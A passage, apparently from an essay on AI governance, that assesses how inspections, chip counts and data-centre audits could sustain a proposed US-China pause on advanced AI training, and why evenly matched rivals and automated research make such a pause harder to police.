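Those limits matter for the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities. With Gan's numbers, monitoring would sustain little more than half of the five-year pause even if it cost half as much. The figures depend on invented values for what each country gains and what inspections cost, so the dates mean little by themselves. The mechanism is more convincing. In the model, the time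 to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a pause that also froze the number of chips would be easier to police for longer.

Evenly matched rivals are harder to police. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the rivals start level, an agreement can last only if a cheater would need a long secret lead before it could use that lead decisively. The leading American labs are nearly level. Their leads on public rankings have lasted for weeks or a few months and have not yet let any of them shut out the others, which gives inspectors some time. Automated research could take that time away by making the same few months of secret work far more valuable.

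Gan's calculation leaves out a risk of monitoring. Inspectors who can prove that a country or lab is complying may also learn how to attack its systems or copy its methods. Some arms control scholars think this is why such agreements are rare. Counting chips from outside a building reveals much less than reading research notes, but it would also miss the secret training methods that inspectors most need to find.
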